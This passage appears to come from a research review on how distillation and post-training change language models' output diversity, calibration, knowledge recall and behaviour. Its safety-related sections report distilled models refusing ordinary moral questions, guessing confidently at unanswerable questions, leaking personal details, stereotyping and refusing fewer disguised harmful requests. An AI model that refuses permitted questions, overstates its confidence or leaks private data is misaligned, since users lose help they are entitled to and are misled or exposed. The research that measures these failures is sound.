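Their main measure uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point the same way. Semantic diversity is the average distance over all pairs of answers, and sixteen answers form 120 pairs. For example, fifteen identical answers and one unrelated answer, at a distance of 0.9 from the others, would score 0.11.

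The base model averaged 0.32 over the 15 tasks, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

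In the Think lineage, essentially all of the loss of diversity came from fine-tuning on the two teachers' traces. Diversity fell on every task, by between 45 per cent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 80 per cent on one of the summary tasks. The Instruct lineage lost less at SFT and more at DPO, and finished at about the same level. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects when a model loses diversity more than how much it loses in total.

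Most of the RL-Zero models changed little in training, which may be why they kept much of their variety. This makes their result weaker evidence for reinforcement learning over distillation. These models solved 50 to 61 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. A language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One later RL-Zero model, however, learned to solve about two-thirds of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Its overall diversity there stayed at the base model's level, although its correct solutions were more alike than the base model's.

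### Questions of value

The loss was especially large on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, where semantic diversity fell 78 per cent, from 0.408 in the base model to 0.091 in the finished Think model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the two teachers, whose answers cannot represent the range of views needed for such questions.

However, the finished Instruct model scored 0.090, so it lost just as much diversity despite its broader mix of sources. This may be partly because it was built on the Think model's SFT, but the loss is not specific to a model trained only on two reasoning teachers.

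Think's answers became much more alike as texts but still made conflicting claims, so the 78 per cent fall does not mean that 78 per cent of the viewpoints disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues also had a classifier judge whether sentences from different answers agreed with or contradicted each other, with a score above 1 meaning more contradiction than agreement. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. The researchers could not tell whether the conflicts reflected different positions or incoherence.

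Some of the base model's variety on PRISM probably also had little value. The judge preferred Think's answers to the base model's in about 94 per cent of comparisons. A base model may wander off the subject or break off halfway, and either would raise its diversity score. The researchers could separate good variety from bad on tasks with checkable answers, but not on PRISM, which has no answer key.

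### Wrong answers and different wording

Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on six tasks using only correct answers, and the results differed greatly between subjects. On HumanEval, the Instruct model's diversity fell from 0.411 to 0.093 over all answers, but only from 0.123 to 0.091 among correct ones, so nearly all the variety it lost was in programs that did not work. On GSM8K, Think's diversity fell from 0.172 to 0.051 over all answers and from 0.135 to 0.050 among correct ones, so the loss there was mostly a narrowing in how the model presents correct solutions.

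This loss of diversity makes majority voting less useful. If a model answers a question 16 times and reports the most common answer, its mistakes can cancel out, but only if the attempts differ. Voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0 to 80.4 per cent. It raised Think's by 0.4 points, from a much higher starting point. Training experiments have used pass@k to test more directly whether distillation also leaves a model unable to solve problems it could solve before.

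Karouzos and colleagues also say that Think kept more diversity among its correct answers than Instruct did. The finished Think model scored 0.187 on IFEval and Instruct scored 0.155, but Think's lead on algebra, geometry and a second programming test is 0.006 or less. On GSM8K, Instruct scored higher, with 0.074 to Think's 0.050. The claim is true of most of these tasks, but the difference is usually too small to matter.

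While the answers grew closer in meaning, their wording often became more varied. The researchers counted distinct sequences of one to five tokens, correcting for length. On story prompts, this score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.540 to 0.199. Base models tend to repeat phrases at low temperatures, which may account for part of the rise. Still, a researcher who measured only wording would have concluded that distillation made the stories more diverse.

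### Whether the lost variety comes back

Karouzos and colleagues report that turning off the Think models' written reasoning did not restore diversity on any task. They turned it off by starting each answer with an empty reasoning block, so that the models went straight to the answer. If the reasoning had been steering the models to the same answer every time, this should have increased diversity.

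Switching off the finished model's reasoning barely changed its diversity on most tasks. On PRISM diversity went from 0.091 to 0.102, and over the 12 tasks other than summaries the average was 0.118 with or without reasoning. But diversity rose substantially on the three summary tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts it went from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. These summaries were also much worse, and the judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5 per cent of the time, down from 38.2 per cent. Apart from such poor summaries, switching off the reasoning restored almost no diversity, so most of the narrowing comes from what the model learned, not from writing out its reasoning first.

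Further training did more. Because the Instruct lineage starts from the distilled Think checkpoint, its SFT stage also tests whether new data can undo the loss. Across the 15 tasks it recovered a median of 40 per cent of what the Think SFT had removed, but the median conceals two very different groups of tasks:

| Task | Base | Think after SFT | Instruct after SFT | Instruct, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
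| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 0.115 |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.132 | 0.057 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.202 |
| PRISM (contested topics) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.090 |
| WildBench (varied user requests) | 0.335 | 0.160 | 0.129 | 0.118 |

More than 80 per cent of the lost diversity returned in algebra and on TruthfulQA, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for stories and contested topics and about 1 per cent on HumanEval. Diversity fell further on WildBench and IFEval.

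Part of the recovery in diversity came from worse answers. The share of news summaries that the judge preferred to the reference fell from 97 to 20 per cent, and accuracy in algebra fell from 76 to 56 per cent. But diversity among correct algebra answers also rose, from 0.051 to 0.110, close to the base model's 0.119. In algebra at least, a model narrowed by distillation could still learn to give varied correct answers. The experiment cannot show whether the base model's own variety came back or the new sources supplied a different kind. DPO then removed most of the gain in diversity.

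Another weakness of the design is that no run changed only the number of teachers. Think and Instruct differ in their sources, in whether the examples contain reasoning, and in their starting points. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless advise developers who value diversity to avoid distilling from only one or two models. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) gives this advice some independent support. It varied the number of sources of synthetic fine-tuning data and found that using more of them can reduce the narrowing of a model's output.

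The two lineages share an ancestor and went through similar DPO and RLVR stages, so their common final level of diversity is also limited evidence that the SFT data does not affect how low diversity goes. A model that reached the same level from the base model through varied SFT data alone would be stronger evidence.

### Time is a river

All of this assumes that the base model's output is varied and that later training makes it more uniform. The opposing view is that the base model already strongly favours certain answers, and that this shows once it starts to behave like an assistant. Much of the argument concerns a single prompt that asks for a metaphor about time.

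Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the prompt well known in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 leading models 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, and sampled 50 answers per model to each request. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Across all the models, most answers to the request for a metaphor about time said that time is a river.

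A similarity of 0.8 needs a baseline to be meaningful. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the baseline should be other answers to the same request. They took pairs of such answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, which still shows some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests implied.

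Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and found that 80.5 per cent used a river, the clear favourite. The rest used many rarer images. People have also long compared time to a river, and there is no reliable human baseline for how often they do. The researchers tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the origin of such favourites. They first measured similarity after each training stage, using the same 100 requests. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it was 0.790 after SFT, 0.822 after DPO and 0.831 after RLVR. They took this as a sign that convergence is already strong after SFT. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.706, 0.802 and 0.807. Pairs of different ideas score about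 0.7 on the same embedding model, so Tülu 3's score after SFT is hardly evidence of convergence. Most of its increase came with DPO.

### Planting a metaphor

Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B themselves, using 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of these metaphors concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used their usual images. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model for 100 metaphors on each topic. For most topics, one image was still clearly the most common, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. The fine-tuning data had supplied only the form, so these images must have come from the base model.

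In the next experiment they added a single metaphor for each topic. When it used the image that was already most common, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, the figure was 1 to 12 per cent. A final set of metaphors used food, with time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake. The model adopted none of these, even though the test prompts matched the training prompts word for word. The main runs trained only a small set of added parameters, but full fine-tuning gave the same result.

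Fortier and colleagues conclude from this that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their own follow-up contradicts the second claim. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training set, the model picked it up from five to seven copies, less than 1 per cent of about a thousand examples. The model went through the set about 14 times, so it was trained on the metaphor at least 70 times, but a teacher's habits can recur far more often in two million traces. The experiments show that a base model does not pick up a rare oddity, but suggest that it would if the oddity kept recurring.

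The most direct evidence for the latent view comes from an experiment without fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". When no text preceded the sentence, the completions varied widely, and Llama's included a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." preceded it, 87 per cent of Llama's completions compared time to a river, while 85 per cent of Olmo 3's and 76 per cent of Qwen3 8B's compared it to a thief.

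The persona selection model would predict this, because a cheerful offer of help is evidence about who is writing, and the base model assigns more probability to what such a writer would say. The effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. When the researchers first showed Llama three well-known metaphors, it chose a river in 82 per cent of cases. When they showed it three less conventional ones, it chose a river in 27 per cent, and no other image became dominant.

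Some of the loss of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found after SFT may come from a change in the kind of text the model predicts by default. With a suitable prompt, the model may still be able to write in the base model's other styles, a possibility that steering tests on Olmo 3 address. Measuring the base model on all 15 tasks with an assistant-style opening would also show how much of the 62 per cent loss a prompt alone can produce.

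The latent view cannot explain everything in the Olmo results. Correct algebra answers were more than twice as diverse after SFT on the Instruct data as after SFT on the Think data. If SFT only brought out preferences that the base model already had, the two datasets should have led to about the same diversity. Later training can also change which metaphor the model favours. When the base version of Olmo 3 writes as an assistant, it favours comparing time to a thief, while the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its post-trained checkpoints all compare time to a river.

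### Elias in the lighthouse

Different models can also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the answers of different models. Two different ideas would score about as high as the bottom of that range, but some individual cases are stronger evidence. For example, two Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes, but they didn't test either.

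Stories are a clearer example because repeated names and places are easy to count. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI (the maker of Olmo) to write a story, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51 per cent, the word "keeper" in 48 per cent and a character named Elias in 26.5 per cent.

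Since Olmo's training data is public, Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The name Elias occurs 2.7 times per million words in contemporary novels, 4.0 times in the fiction among Olmo's pretraining data and 52.7 times in the stories among its post-training data. In the generated stories it occurs 2,428 times per million. The 11 words were most common in the data for the later stages:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with one of the 11 words | Share |
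|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno emphasise preference data and suggest that a small dataset can have a disproportionate effect when combined with a powerful alignment method. They suspect that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and sexual content common in the other stories, and so towards harmless stories about clockmakers and lighthouse keepers.

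This could plausibly explain the sameness without distillation, but the data does not rule distillation out. Two-thirds of the lighthouse-type stories are in the SFT data, and some are in sets named after the teachers DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. In one such set, 6.9 per cent of nearly 4,000 stories contain one of the words, which is close to the DPO rate. Qwen 3 32B also wrote the preferred answers in Think's DPO stage. Hamilton and Mimno counted words in each stage's data but sampled stories only from the finished model. Sampling stories from Olmo's base, SFT and DPO checkpoints would show at which stage the name Elias starts to appear.

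### Alike in meaning, different in form

If models were copying one another wholesale, they should share habits of style as well as ideas. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested this with 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and manner. They applied them to 18 models, with at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 open-ended prompts. To put the measures on one scale, they calculated

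N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within),

where D_within is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same prompt, D_between is the same for two different models, and D_random is the distance between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. If N is 1, answers from two models are as close as two answers from one model. If it is 0, they are no closer than random pairs.

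| Measure | N |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity of whole answers | 0.905 |
| Meaning matched sentence by sentence | 0.805 |
| Use of lists | 0.700 |
| Length | 0.433 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| Opening phrases | 0.115 |
| Closing phrases | 0.101 |

Models therefore express similar ideas but open and close their answers differently. The top figure overstates how similar the models are, because the random pairs are so far apart. The raw embedding distance is 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models, so answers from two models are about 1.7 times as far apart as answers from one. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same problem of overstatement in the earlier work, and Qiu and colleagues use N to rank the measures, not as an absolute scale.

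They also had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings of meaning at 0.42, compared with 0.61 for the sentence-by-sentence measure, and did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form. Karouzos and colleagues used a different embedding model, but theirs also reduces each answer to a single vector. Their 62 per cent is best read as a large loss of variety in overall content, though its exact size is quite uncertain.

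Qiu and colleagues studied five model families from 2024 to 2026 and found that individual models became more repetitive, while differences between models mostly grew. Distances between outputs from the same model fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Distances between models rose on 14 of 21, and the gap in closing phrases grew by 169 per cent. Model sizes and designs also changed over this period, so the trend has no single explanation. It fits the idea that each model is settling into its own style better than the idea that all models are converging on the same one.

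Training stages appear to affect models' ideas and style differently. In Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, Qiu and colleagues found that distinctive openings and formatting emerged during SFT, when a student learns to copy its teachers' text. The embedding distance between models then fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, while differences in openings, closings and headings increased. Students may pick up a teacher's style during SFT, but these comparisons do not separate models that share a teacher from models that do not.

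## Released distilled models compared with their relatives

Few developers publish a checkpoint from every stage of training, as Olmo's developers did. For most distilled models, outsiders can only compare the finished student with its relatives, including its starting model, its teacher, and the instruct model, which is the original developer's assistant version of the same base. Some families also include a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. These comparisons cover models that people use, but the relatives differ in more ways than distillation.

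### Where each student started

The table lists the starting models of DeepSeek's six students and of some later students that also learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

| Student | Starting model | Kind of starting model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Specialised for mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Specialised for mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | General base model |
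| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | General base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | General base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Assistant |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | General base model |
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Assistant |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Assistant |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Assistant |

Many studies compare R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct instead of with its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. Both models descend from Qwen2.5-32B, but DeepSeek trained the first on reasoning traces, while Qwen's developers trained the second to be an assistant. If the distilled model follows instructions less well, the reason may be that it never received that assistant training.

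The two smallest Qwen students are also harder to compare, because their starting models may have lost some general knowledge during extra training on mathematics before distillation began.

### Facts a model holds and facts it can find

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, gave four models from the Qwen2.5-32B family three tests of factual recall. PopQA has open-ended questions, while each MedConceptsQA question gives a medical code, such as 57.95 (replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter), and four descriptions to choose from. The third test uses the same format for 94 patent codes. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers scored its most common answer.

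They also varied the prompt. A direct prompt asked for the answer alone. A structured prompt told the model to recall the category the code belongs to, consider each option and then choose. For PopQA, it told the model to identify the type of fact, recall what was relevant and then answer. The scores are percentages:

| Model | PopQA, direct | PopQA, structured | Medical codes, direct | Medical codes, structured | Patent codes, direct | Patent codes, structured |
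|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28.1 | 29.9 | 22.1 | 40.4 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Distilled from R1 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 37.5 | 44.7 | 34.0 | 33.0 |
| Instruct | 30.2 | 31.0 | 37.9 | 46.9 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| Reinforcement-trained | 38.6 | 37.5 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 35.0 | 36.0 |

The distilled model does worse than the reinforcement-trained one in every column. It also does worse than the instruct model on medical codes and the base model on patent codes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation is ineffective for retrieving knowledge.

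On PopQA, the distilled model beat both its base model and its instruct sibling, so that conclusion goes too far. PopQA is the test closest to plain factual recall, and the student started from the base model, so the comparison gives no sign of a net loss of facts. The patent results don't outweigh this, because with 94 questions, chance alone could easily produce a six-point gap.

The student's gain over its base is also hard to interpret. On direct questions about medical codes, the base model scored 22.1 per cent, below the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. It evidently struggled with the format, so its score is a poor measure of what it knew. The PopQA margins are uncertain too, because the paper elsewhere reports the instruct model's score on direct questions as 25.2 per cent, not 30.2.

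The structured prompts help to separate missing facts from facts that a model fails to retrieve. The clearest case involves two much larger relatives, the assistant DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. On medical codes, V3 scored 54.1 per cent with direct prompts and 71.7 with structured prompts, while R1 scored 77.8 and 79.2. The structured prompt contains no information about the codes, so V3 must already have held much of the knowledge it seemed to lack with direct prompts. Some of that knowledge may have been partial, because a model can rule out wrong options without being able to identify the right one.

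The distilled Qwen model also had knowledge that it did not use. With the structured prompt, its score on medical codes rose by 7.2 points, and its gap to the reinforcement-trained model shrank from 10.7 points to 5.8. The prompt made almost no difference to its PopQA score. The remaining gap could consist of facts that the distilled model lost, facts that the other model learned in its own post-training, or facts that this prompt fails to bring out.

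Zhang and colleagues read 40 wrong answers that the student gave to structured prompts. DeepSeek-R1 typically worked down the classification, from 81 to 81.3 to 81.36, while the student often stopped at the first level or skipped the classification. In 80 per cent of the wrong answers, the student wrote phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" but kept its first guess. In the other 20 per cent, it switched back and forth between options and ended on a wrong one.

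The researchers infer that the student had copied the language of self-correction without learning to correct itself. This is plausible, but they counted these patterns only in the student's wrong answers and did not compare them with another model's wrong answers. A failed attempt to recall an answer also doesn't show that the student had learned it. In one example, the student gave code 77.24 as the removal of vaginal packing, suggested a biopsy and a gland procedure, and then returned to its first answer. A model that had never learned the code might write much the same thing.

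Their preferred explanation is that reinforcement learning gives a model practice at searching its own memory. They support this with a separate experiment in which reinforcement learning on obscure facts enabled a Qwen3 model to recall 10.1 per cent of 208 less obscure facts it had previously missed. SFT on the same questions enabled it to recall only about 1 per cent. However, the SFT examples contained answers without a teacher's reasoning, so the experiment does not test distillation.

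### Skills the starting model had

Comparisons with a student's actual starting model are clearest when that model was already an assistant. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, made four such comparisons. Three of them appear below, with all scores as percentages:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.5 | 89.8 | 95.6 | 19.5 |
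| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.6 | 76.9 | 89.2 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 67.1 | 77.3 | 95.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 58.1 | 54.2 | 46.0 | 5.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 43.8 | 37.3 | 49.4 | 4.9 |

MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. The IFEval score is the share of prompts for which a model follows every instruction. StrongReject and WildJailbreak contain harmful requests, and the requests in WildJailbreak are disguised. The score on both is the share of requests that the model refused.

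R1-Distill-Llama-70B kept its exam score but lost 13 points on IFEval. On LiveBench, another benchmark, its score for following instructions fell from 85.4 to 71.9 and its score for language comprehension from 43.8 to 33.1, while its score for data analysis rose from 51.8 to 57.0. Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to reasoning that focuses on the content of a request and neglects its form. In one case, the user wanted the answer to end with an exact phrase. The model listed five sensible steps but failed the test because it added the word "the" to its last sentence.

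The other students lost much more, and the amount of distillation does not explain the difference. The largest fall on MMLU-Pro was in s1.1, which was trained on only 1,000 traces, compared with about 800,000 for DeepSeek's students. Its starting model was also smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of traces, but it does show that light distillation can cause a large loss.

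A further experiment suggests that s1.1 retained the exam material. The researchers had GPT-4o summarise s1.1's reasoning on each question, then had s1.1 answer from the summary instead of the original reasoning. Its score rose from 43.8 to 69.6, slightly above that of its starting model, though GPT-4o may have corrected some mistakes. In a separate test without GPT-4o, s1.1 scored 48.4 when made to skip its reasoning entirely, so its own reasoning was lowering its score. Its ability to follow instructions recovered less, rising from 37.3 to 54.2 with the summaries, still far below the original 77.3.

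R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused 28.3 per cent of WildJailbreak's disguised requests when it reasoned first and 89.1 per cent when it skipped the reasoning. The starting model had refused 19.5 per cent. Skipping the reasoning also cut the distilled model's MMLU-Pro score to 41.2, so it is not a suitable fix for general use. But the difference in refusals is evidence against the model having a single fixed character, because the same weights produced both refusal rates.

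### Stereotypes and unanswerable questions

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared four of DeepSeek's distilled models with instruct models from the same families on other aspects of an assistant's behaviour. They averaged results over the four distilled models, which were the Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and the Llama model with 8 billion.

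The stereotyping test presents statements such as "Rich people are smelly" and asks the model to agree or disagree. With ordinary prompts, a judge model labelled 10.50 per cent of the students' answers as stereotyped, compared with 4.91 per cent for the instruct models. With prompts designed to provoke bias in general, the figures were 8.75 and 1.82 per cent.

Another test used questions about news from August to December 2025, after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study. The instruct models declined to answer 24.52 per cent of these questions and the students 8.15 per cent, so the students guessed more often when they had no way of knowing. Guesses were unlikely to be right, since the questions were open-ended and the instruct models answered only about 5 per cent correctly.

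On some tests, however, the students were more cautious than the instruct models. On simple moral questions, to be answered "wrong" or "not wrong", the students refused to answer 32 per cent of the time and the instruct models 0.52 per cent. When the prompt contained other people's personal details and three examples of declining to reveal them, the students leaked a detail in 5.12 per cent of cases and the instruct models in 22.36 per cent.

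Two of the four students started as mathematics models and two as general base models, so they had little or no assistant training to preserve. Kini and colleagues present these results as a test of whether training for reasoning preserves alignment, but the gaps cannot show that distillation removed a safeguard. They do show what a user would notice on switching from the instruct model to the student.

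The study also gives reason to doubt that distillation has a typical effect on refusals. One group of distilled models hardly ever declined to answer, but smaller versions of s1.1 refused 77.39 per cent of the questions from after the cutoff and 73.55 per cent of similar questions from 2023, whose answers could have been in their training data. The study categorises these s1.1 models separately, under supervised fine-tuning, but they too learned from reasoning traces, and Zhao and colleagues class s1.1 as a distilled model.

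### Three measures of confidence

Refusing an unanswerable question is a crude way to express uncertainty. Finer measures of confidence capture different things, and a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another.

Token probabilities measure a model's confidence well when the answer is a single letter or a short name. They are less informative after a long reasoning trace, because the trace has usually reached an answer by then and the model gives that answer a probability near 1 whether or not it is right.

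The confidence a model states on request is ordinary text, so training can change it without changing the token probabilities of the model's answers. Hedging words such as "maybe" and "I think" are also ordinary text, but they appear unprompted and may be only a matter of style. A model asked for the capital of Australia could write "Wait, maybe it's Sydney", answer "Canberra" with a token probability of 0.99, and then state that it is 70 per cent sure.

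The worry that post-training damages calibration began with token probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that RLHF did not improve the model's exam performance and, according to Zhang and colleagues, could reduce its calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues later found the same kind of overconfidence in many smaller post-trained models. The GPT-4 result led many people to expect that any heavy post-training would damage calibration, but it is only a precedent for distilled models, because GPT-4's post-training was not distillation from a stronger model.

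### Stated confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result when they compared Qwen models in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 unambiguous search questions from NonambigQA. After answering, each model chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

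| Measure | Instruct, TriviaQA | Distilled, TriviaQA | Instruct, NonambigQA | Distilled, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.718 | 0.727 | 0.517 | 0.491 |
| ECE | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| Brier score | 0.176 | 0.157 | 0.303 | 0.241 |
| AUROC | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.720 | 0.749 |

On TriviaQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 13 percentage points for the instruct model and about 4 for the distilled model, with almost no difference in accuracy. The instruct model chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80 per cent of questions. The distilled model used a wider range of levels but rarely went below 55 per cent. On NonambigQA, the distilled model's gap was still almost 20 points.

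The other two measures, the Brier score and AUROC, improved less. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782, so the distilled model was scarcely better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Most of its advantage came from giving lower confidence overall.

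Yoon and colleagues attribute the advantage to the reasoning. They interrupted the student at different points in a trace and asked for its answer and confidence. On a question whose answer was the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. Instruct models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way. This suggests that calibration depends on how a model reasons while answering as well as on its training.

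The result does not prove that distillation repairs calibration, for two reasons. First, the instruct model is the student's sibling, so its overconfidence may come from its own post-training, and the student may never have developed it. Second, the student's reasoning rarely included an assessment of its own confidence unprompted. The researchers had to insert the start of one, so the student can produce well-calibrated answers with help but does not do so by default. A separate check showed that the instruct models were still less well calibrated than the student when they also answered in two steps.

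### Hedging words and internal confidence

A further question is whether a model sounds as sure as it is. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had a judge model rate how decisive each step of a trace sounded, from 0 to 1. They compared this with several estimates of the model's internal confidence. If D is decisiveness and C internal confidence, the match for a step is

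F = 1 − |D − C|.

A step worded with 0.9 confidence but with an internal confidence of 0.6 therefore scores 0.7. The researchers average these scores so that each part of the confidence range a model uses counts in proportion to its width.

One study compared R1-0528-Qwen3-8B with its teacher, the full DeepSeek-R1, on two sets of very hard questions. It measured how closely each model's expressed confidence matched its internal confidence, based on token probabilities. On Humanity's Last Exam, the match was 0.785 for the student and 0.736 for the teacher. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it was 0.766 and 0.769. By this measure, the student expressed its confidence at least about as faithfully as the teacher.

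The student and teacher had similar scores but behaved differently. The student sounded surer than the teacher on both tests and had higher internal confidence, although it gave fewer correct answers. Gani and colleagues conclude that a student is no substitute for its teacher in studies of confidence. Part of the difference could arise because the tested teacher may not be the version the student learned from. The student learned from the May 2025 update of R1, while the paper describes the tested teacher only as a compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1.

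A good match between decisiveness and internal confidence also doesn't mean the answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the student's steps had an average decisiveness of 0.680 and an average internal confidence of 0.726, but only 6.3 per cent of its final answers were correct. The averages describe reasoning steps, so they can't be compared directly with accuracy. Still, someone reading the trace would have had little warning that the answer was very likely wrong.

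The researchers compared the student with Qwen3-8B, which has the same base model. Qwen3-8B had very high internal confidence but wrote in a hesitant style, and its match on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.546. They attribute the student's higher match of 0.785 to distillation. However, the Olmo 3 report points out that Qwen3-8B was itself distilled from a larger Qwen model, so the comparison is between two students with different teachers.

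A cleaner comparison in the same paper points in the opposite direction. It uses two instruct models and versions of them that other researchers had fine-tuned on SYNTHETIC-1, a collection of two million traces from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, the results were:

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.804 | 0.739 | 0.797 |
| The same after R1 traces | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.602 |
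| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.959 | 0.909 | 0.854 |
| The same after R1 traces | 0.584 | 0.822 | 0.682 |

Training on R1's traces is sequence distillation, although Gani and colleagues call it reasoning training and discuss it separately from distillation. After this training, both students wrote with far more hesitation and self-questioning. The Llama student's internal confidence rose slightly, and the Qwen student's fell much less than its decisiveness. The students had evidently learned R1's cautious style without a matching change in their own uncertainty. A similar failure appears in the medical code answers, where the student wrote "wait" but kept its first guess.

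The size of these mismatches depends on the method. To estimate internal confidence from token probabilities, the researchers average the negative log-probabilities of the model's top candidates for each token. The average is high when one candidate dominates, because the others are then very unlikely. They divide this average by 8 and cap the result at 1. A different divisor would change every match score, so the direction of a large change is more reliable than its exact size. The researchers also estimated confidence by resampling each step ten times and counting how often the new versions agreed with the original. With this estimate, the average match for R1-0528-Qwen3-8B over five sets of questions was 0.660, compared with 0.784 using token probabilities.

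### Habits of reasoning

Students might also inherit a teacher's way of working through a problem. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by turning reasoning traces into diagrams. In the Game of 24, for example, a player has to make 24 from four numbers, such as 3, 11, 11 and 12, which can be solved as (3 − 11/11) × 12. Each partial solution becomes a point on a tree, and the trace becomes a path that jumps between points as the model calculates, checks an earlier step or backtracks.

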